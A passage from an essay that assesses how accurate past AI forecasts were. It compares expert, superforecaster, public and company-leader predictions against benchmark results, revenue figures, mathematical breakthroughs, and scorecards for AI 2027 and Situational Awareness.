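He thought every group except "others" still favoured the 10-to-25-year band. AGI researchers, who presumably chose the field partly out of optimism about it, clearly did. The preference is much less clear among other AI researchers, because nearly as many of them expected to wait more than 75 years. Clustering also doesn't show that a date is wrong. A 2012 prediction of AGI in 16 to 25 years means 2028 to 2037, which many forecasters now consider reasonable or even late.

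Armstrong and Sotala also argue, without relying on the spreadsheet, that experts judge well when they quickly learn whether they were right, and that nobody who forecasts AGI gets that feedback. People who forecast benchmark results and revenue do get it, often within a year.

### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and experts about threats to humanity, including AI, nuclear war and pandemics. When it published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, it could grade 38 of the 172 questions. Four of those 38 concerned AI's results on tests, and both the superforecasters and the experts had thought the actual results unlikely.

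| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | AI experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| The actual score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The actual score on MMLU (exam questions) | 7.2% | 25% |
| The actual score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

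The experts gave each result a probability two to four times as high as the superforecasters did. This favours the experts' view of AI, but by much less than the roughly 65 to 1 obtained by multiplying the four ratios. Multiplying them assumes that the results are independent, and they are far from it, since a forecaster who underestimated language models would give all four too low a probability.

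Experts may also be optimistic about their own fields. Climate experts forecast that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and superforecasters forecast 0.32 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters were no more accurate than simply extending the current trend.

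### Forecasts for 2025

Forecasters who followed AI closely did better. AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, invited its readers to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025, and 421 people took part. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median answers with the results:

| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
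| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
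| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

Although half of these forecasters expected that by 2030 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, the group underestimated revenue by almost half. This was partly because the survey gave them an outdated starting figure. The correct figure was about $6.4 billion. Many of them expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but even tripling from the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

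### Who was too slow and who was too fast

Todd compared several groups' forecasts with AI progress over the 18 months up to October 2026. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. Experts also underestimated it, but by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. His rule of thumb is that what a company leader expects in six months usually takes six to 18 months.

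Todd also assesses his own forecasts. In August 2025 he forecast a FrontierMath score of 32 per cent by the end of 2026, higher than most of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel expected. The score passed that level within five months. AI Digest's readers had forecast this correctly much earlier, with less evidence. Todd also predicted a score of 23 per cent on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, by the end of 2026, but AI reached 53 per cent a year before that.

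He blames two mistakes. AI had started to improve faster in 2024, and he placed many of his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one in case the change did not last. He also thought of progress in percentage points, but at the bottom of a hard benchmark, going from 2 to 4 per cent can take about as much improvement as going from 10 to 20. A system with a very low score may therefore be closer to a high score than it looks.

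The panel was similarly cautious in forecasting METR's 80% time horizon. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked it to forecast the longest horizon any model would reach by the end of the year. The record was then 1.5 hours, and the median forecasts were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. Before the survey closed, METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, which exceeded the public's forecast and nearly reached the other two with more than seven months left in the year.

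Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months implies a doubling time of about seven months, the rate METR first published in 2025. METR's newer estimate of 4.3 months would have given 5.8 hours, close to Todd's forecast of six. The experts may have had other reasons for their answer, but their forecast would have been more accurate if they had extended the recent trend.

### The mathematical problem expected in 2054

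The largest known error is in a forecast of when AI would solve a major open mathematical problem. Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054, but AI solved one in September 2026.

A median that is 28 years too late may be a smaller error than it sounds. If the yearly chance were constant, a 50 per cent chance by 2054 would imply about a 4 per cent chance by September 2026. Todd, who followed AI much more closely than most researchers, gave a 7 per cent chance by the end of 2027. In 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* asked experts an easier question, which also counted problems that AI substantially helped to solve. Their median was a 60 per cent chance by 2040, which on the same assumption implies about 6 per cent in the first year. All of these figures imply that the event was unlikely so soon, but not impossible.

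Mathematicians were also surprised when OpenAI announced solutions to more than a hundred open problems on 6 October 2026. Two days later, Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected responses. Tim Santens had thought one of the results was "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer was stunned to find a trick from his own papers in the solutions to two almost unrelated problems.

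In 2012 Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann hypothesis to explain why such events are hard to forecast. They distinguished "grind", steady work that managers can schedule, from "insight", which nobody can schedule. They suggested that the age of the hypothesis hinted that a proof was probably not close. A proof came 14 years later. The difficulty of predicting an insight should widen a forecast of AGI in both directions, though people often cite the need for new insights as a reason to expect AGI late.

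Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, recalls that twenty years ago even sceptical computer scientists said that AI solving the Millennium problems would be a warning sign to take seriously. He complains that people now say nobody ever doubted AI could do such things, and then name a new feat that would change their minds. It is harder for people to revise their past expectations in this way when they have written their forecasts down.

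### AI 2027 and Situational Awareness

Few forecasts contain as many checkable details as the scenario *AI 2027*. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their own scenario with what happened. They expressed the results as a pace, with 1 meaning that progress matched the scenario. If AI took twelve months to reach a level the scenario expected after six, the pace would be 0.5.

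In February 2026 the AI 2027 forecasters estimated that overall progress was running at about 65 per cent of the pace in their scenario, and in July they revised the estimate to about 75 per cent. AI 2027 predicted a score of 85 per cent on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5 per cent. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion four months later than predicted, while its annualised revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion instead of $18 billion. The time horizon of AI systems grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the forecasters' model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of a curve they had published by mistake.

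The overall figure depends on the averaging method. Lifland and colleagues grouped similar predictions before averaging, which gave 58 to 66 per cent. Counting each prediction equally would have given a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84 per cent. In August they raised their estimate to between 70 and 90 per cent, but they had also dropped some old predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, which were among the scenario's least accurate. Some of the increase may therefore come from the change in which predictions they counted.

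The scenario also contained mistakes that a comparison of pace does not capture. In the scenario, by mid-2026 China was merging its AI projects under state control and the leading American company was secure against organised criminals. Lifland and colleagues saw no sign of such a merger and did not think Anthropic or OpenAI had achieved that level of security.

For months, Lifland and colleagues found that progress was slower than their scenario had predicted. But their August model erred in the other direction, giving a very low probability to the speed-up they later inferred from METR's November report.

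Leopold Aschenbrenner's well-known essay *Situational Awareness* argued in June 2024 that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible". *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades three of its eight predictions as on track, including huge growth in investment. It grades the prediction that freely available models would fade as wrong, because Chinese ones were only three to six months behind the best models. The other four, including the one about AGI, were still undecided. The grader relied heavily on Claude for the research, and at least one figure is wrong. The scorecard gives 2040 as the date by which researchers expected a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI, but *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported 2047.

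### Forecasts that were too fast

Company leaders have missed several prominent deadlines. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that tracks bold public predictions, had settled five of its 11 by September 2026 and marked four as missed. One was Hinton's forecast about radiologists. The other three were about 2025:

- Elon Musk said in March 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human the following year.
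- Dario Amodei said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months.
- Sam Altman wrote in January 2025 that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce.

Some of these forecasts were worse than others. AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, so Amodei's forecast looks about a year early for companies like his own, which roughly fits Todd's rule. Altman's forecast is hard to prove wrong because he wrote "may", and programmers did start handing real work to agents in 2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo note that Anthropic's coding agent was earning more than $500 million a year by that September. There is much less evidence that agents changed whole companies' output in 2025. Musk's forecast was the furthest off, because even the models of late 2026 fail at work that many people can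 do.

Counting forecasts as hits or misses treats one that was six months too early the same as one that was decades too early. It also ignores the probabilities that forecasters gave. The one hit is Eliezer Yudkowsky's bet with Paul Christiano that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky had put the chance at 16 per cent or more and Christiano had put it at 8 per cent, so Yudkowsky's forecast was better, but he had not called the result likely.

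People who expected AI to have little effect on the wider economy by now have been right. Todd, for example, wrote in early 2025 that most of the economy would probably carry on much as normal for a while, and he has seen no large effect on output or employment since. AI companies' revenue has grown surprisingly fast, but the $100 billion a year that OpenAI and Anthropic were earning between them by July 2026 is only about a third of 1 per cent of American output.

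### What errors about benchmarks imply about AGI

Some forecasters expected AI to reach benchmark scores later than it did. Whether their AGI forecasts are also too late depends on why they expect AGI when they do.

Suppose Nadia and Tomas both expect AI to master today's benchmarks in four years, but it takes two. Tomas thinks AGI will follow a year after that, so his forecast falls from five years to three. Nadia thinks AI will then need another 16 years to learn to handle ordinary jobs without supervision, so hers falls only from 20 years to 18. But if she was wrong about benchmarks because she underestimates AI research in general, she should shorten the 16 years as well. Halving them would bring her forecast down to ten years.

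The records of real forecasters give some support to Nadia's smaller revision. In AI Digest's survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no better at forecasting 2025 than those who expected it later. Epoch AI gives the example of Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who thinks AGI is decades away mainly because he considers benchmarks a poor measure of progress towards it. Todd found that superforecasters had predicted slower recent progress than experts had, yet their median date for AGI is three years earlier. In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risks, though those estimates were about catastrophes, not dates.

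The main evidence for a larger revision is that AI has also improved quickly at messier work. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5 to 41.3 per cent in about a year. Panel members had mostly expected AI to assist with 4 per cent of work tasks by the end of 2025, and Todd gives the actual figure as 5.7 per cent. These results are evidence against the view that AI would stall outside the benchmarks.

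Good forecasters cannot predict the direction of their next revision, because if they could, they would revise now. Yet many AGI forecasts have moved earlier several times. In Grace and colleagues' surveys, the date by which respondents gave human-level AI a 50% chance moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, and Hassabis shortened his forecast twice in 2026. This suggests that forecasters react too little to each surprise. The evidence is weak, though, because the same few advances in language models affected all the forecasters, and Kokotajlo lengthened his forecast in 2025 before shortening it again.

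One forecast about AGI itself can be checked in 2030. Participants in the 2022 tournament estimated the chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put it at 1 per cent and experts at 9 per cent. The result will favour the experts by nine to one if he does, but the superforecasters by only 99 to 91 if he doesn't, which would be almost no evidence about which group understood AI better.
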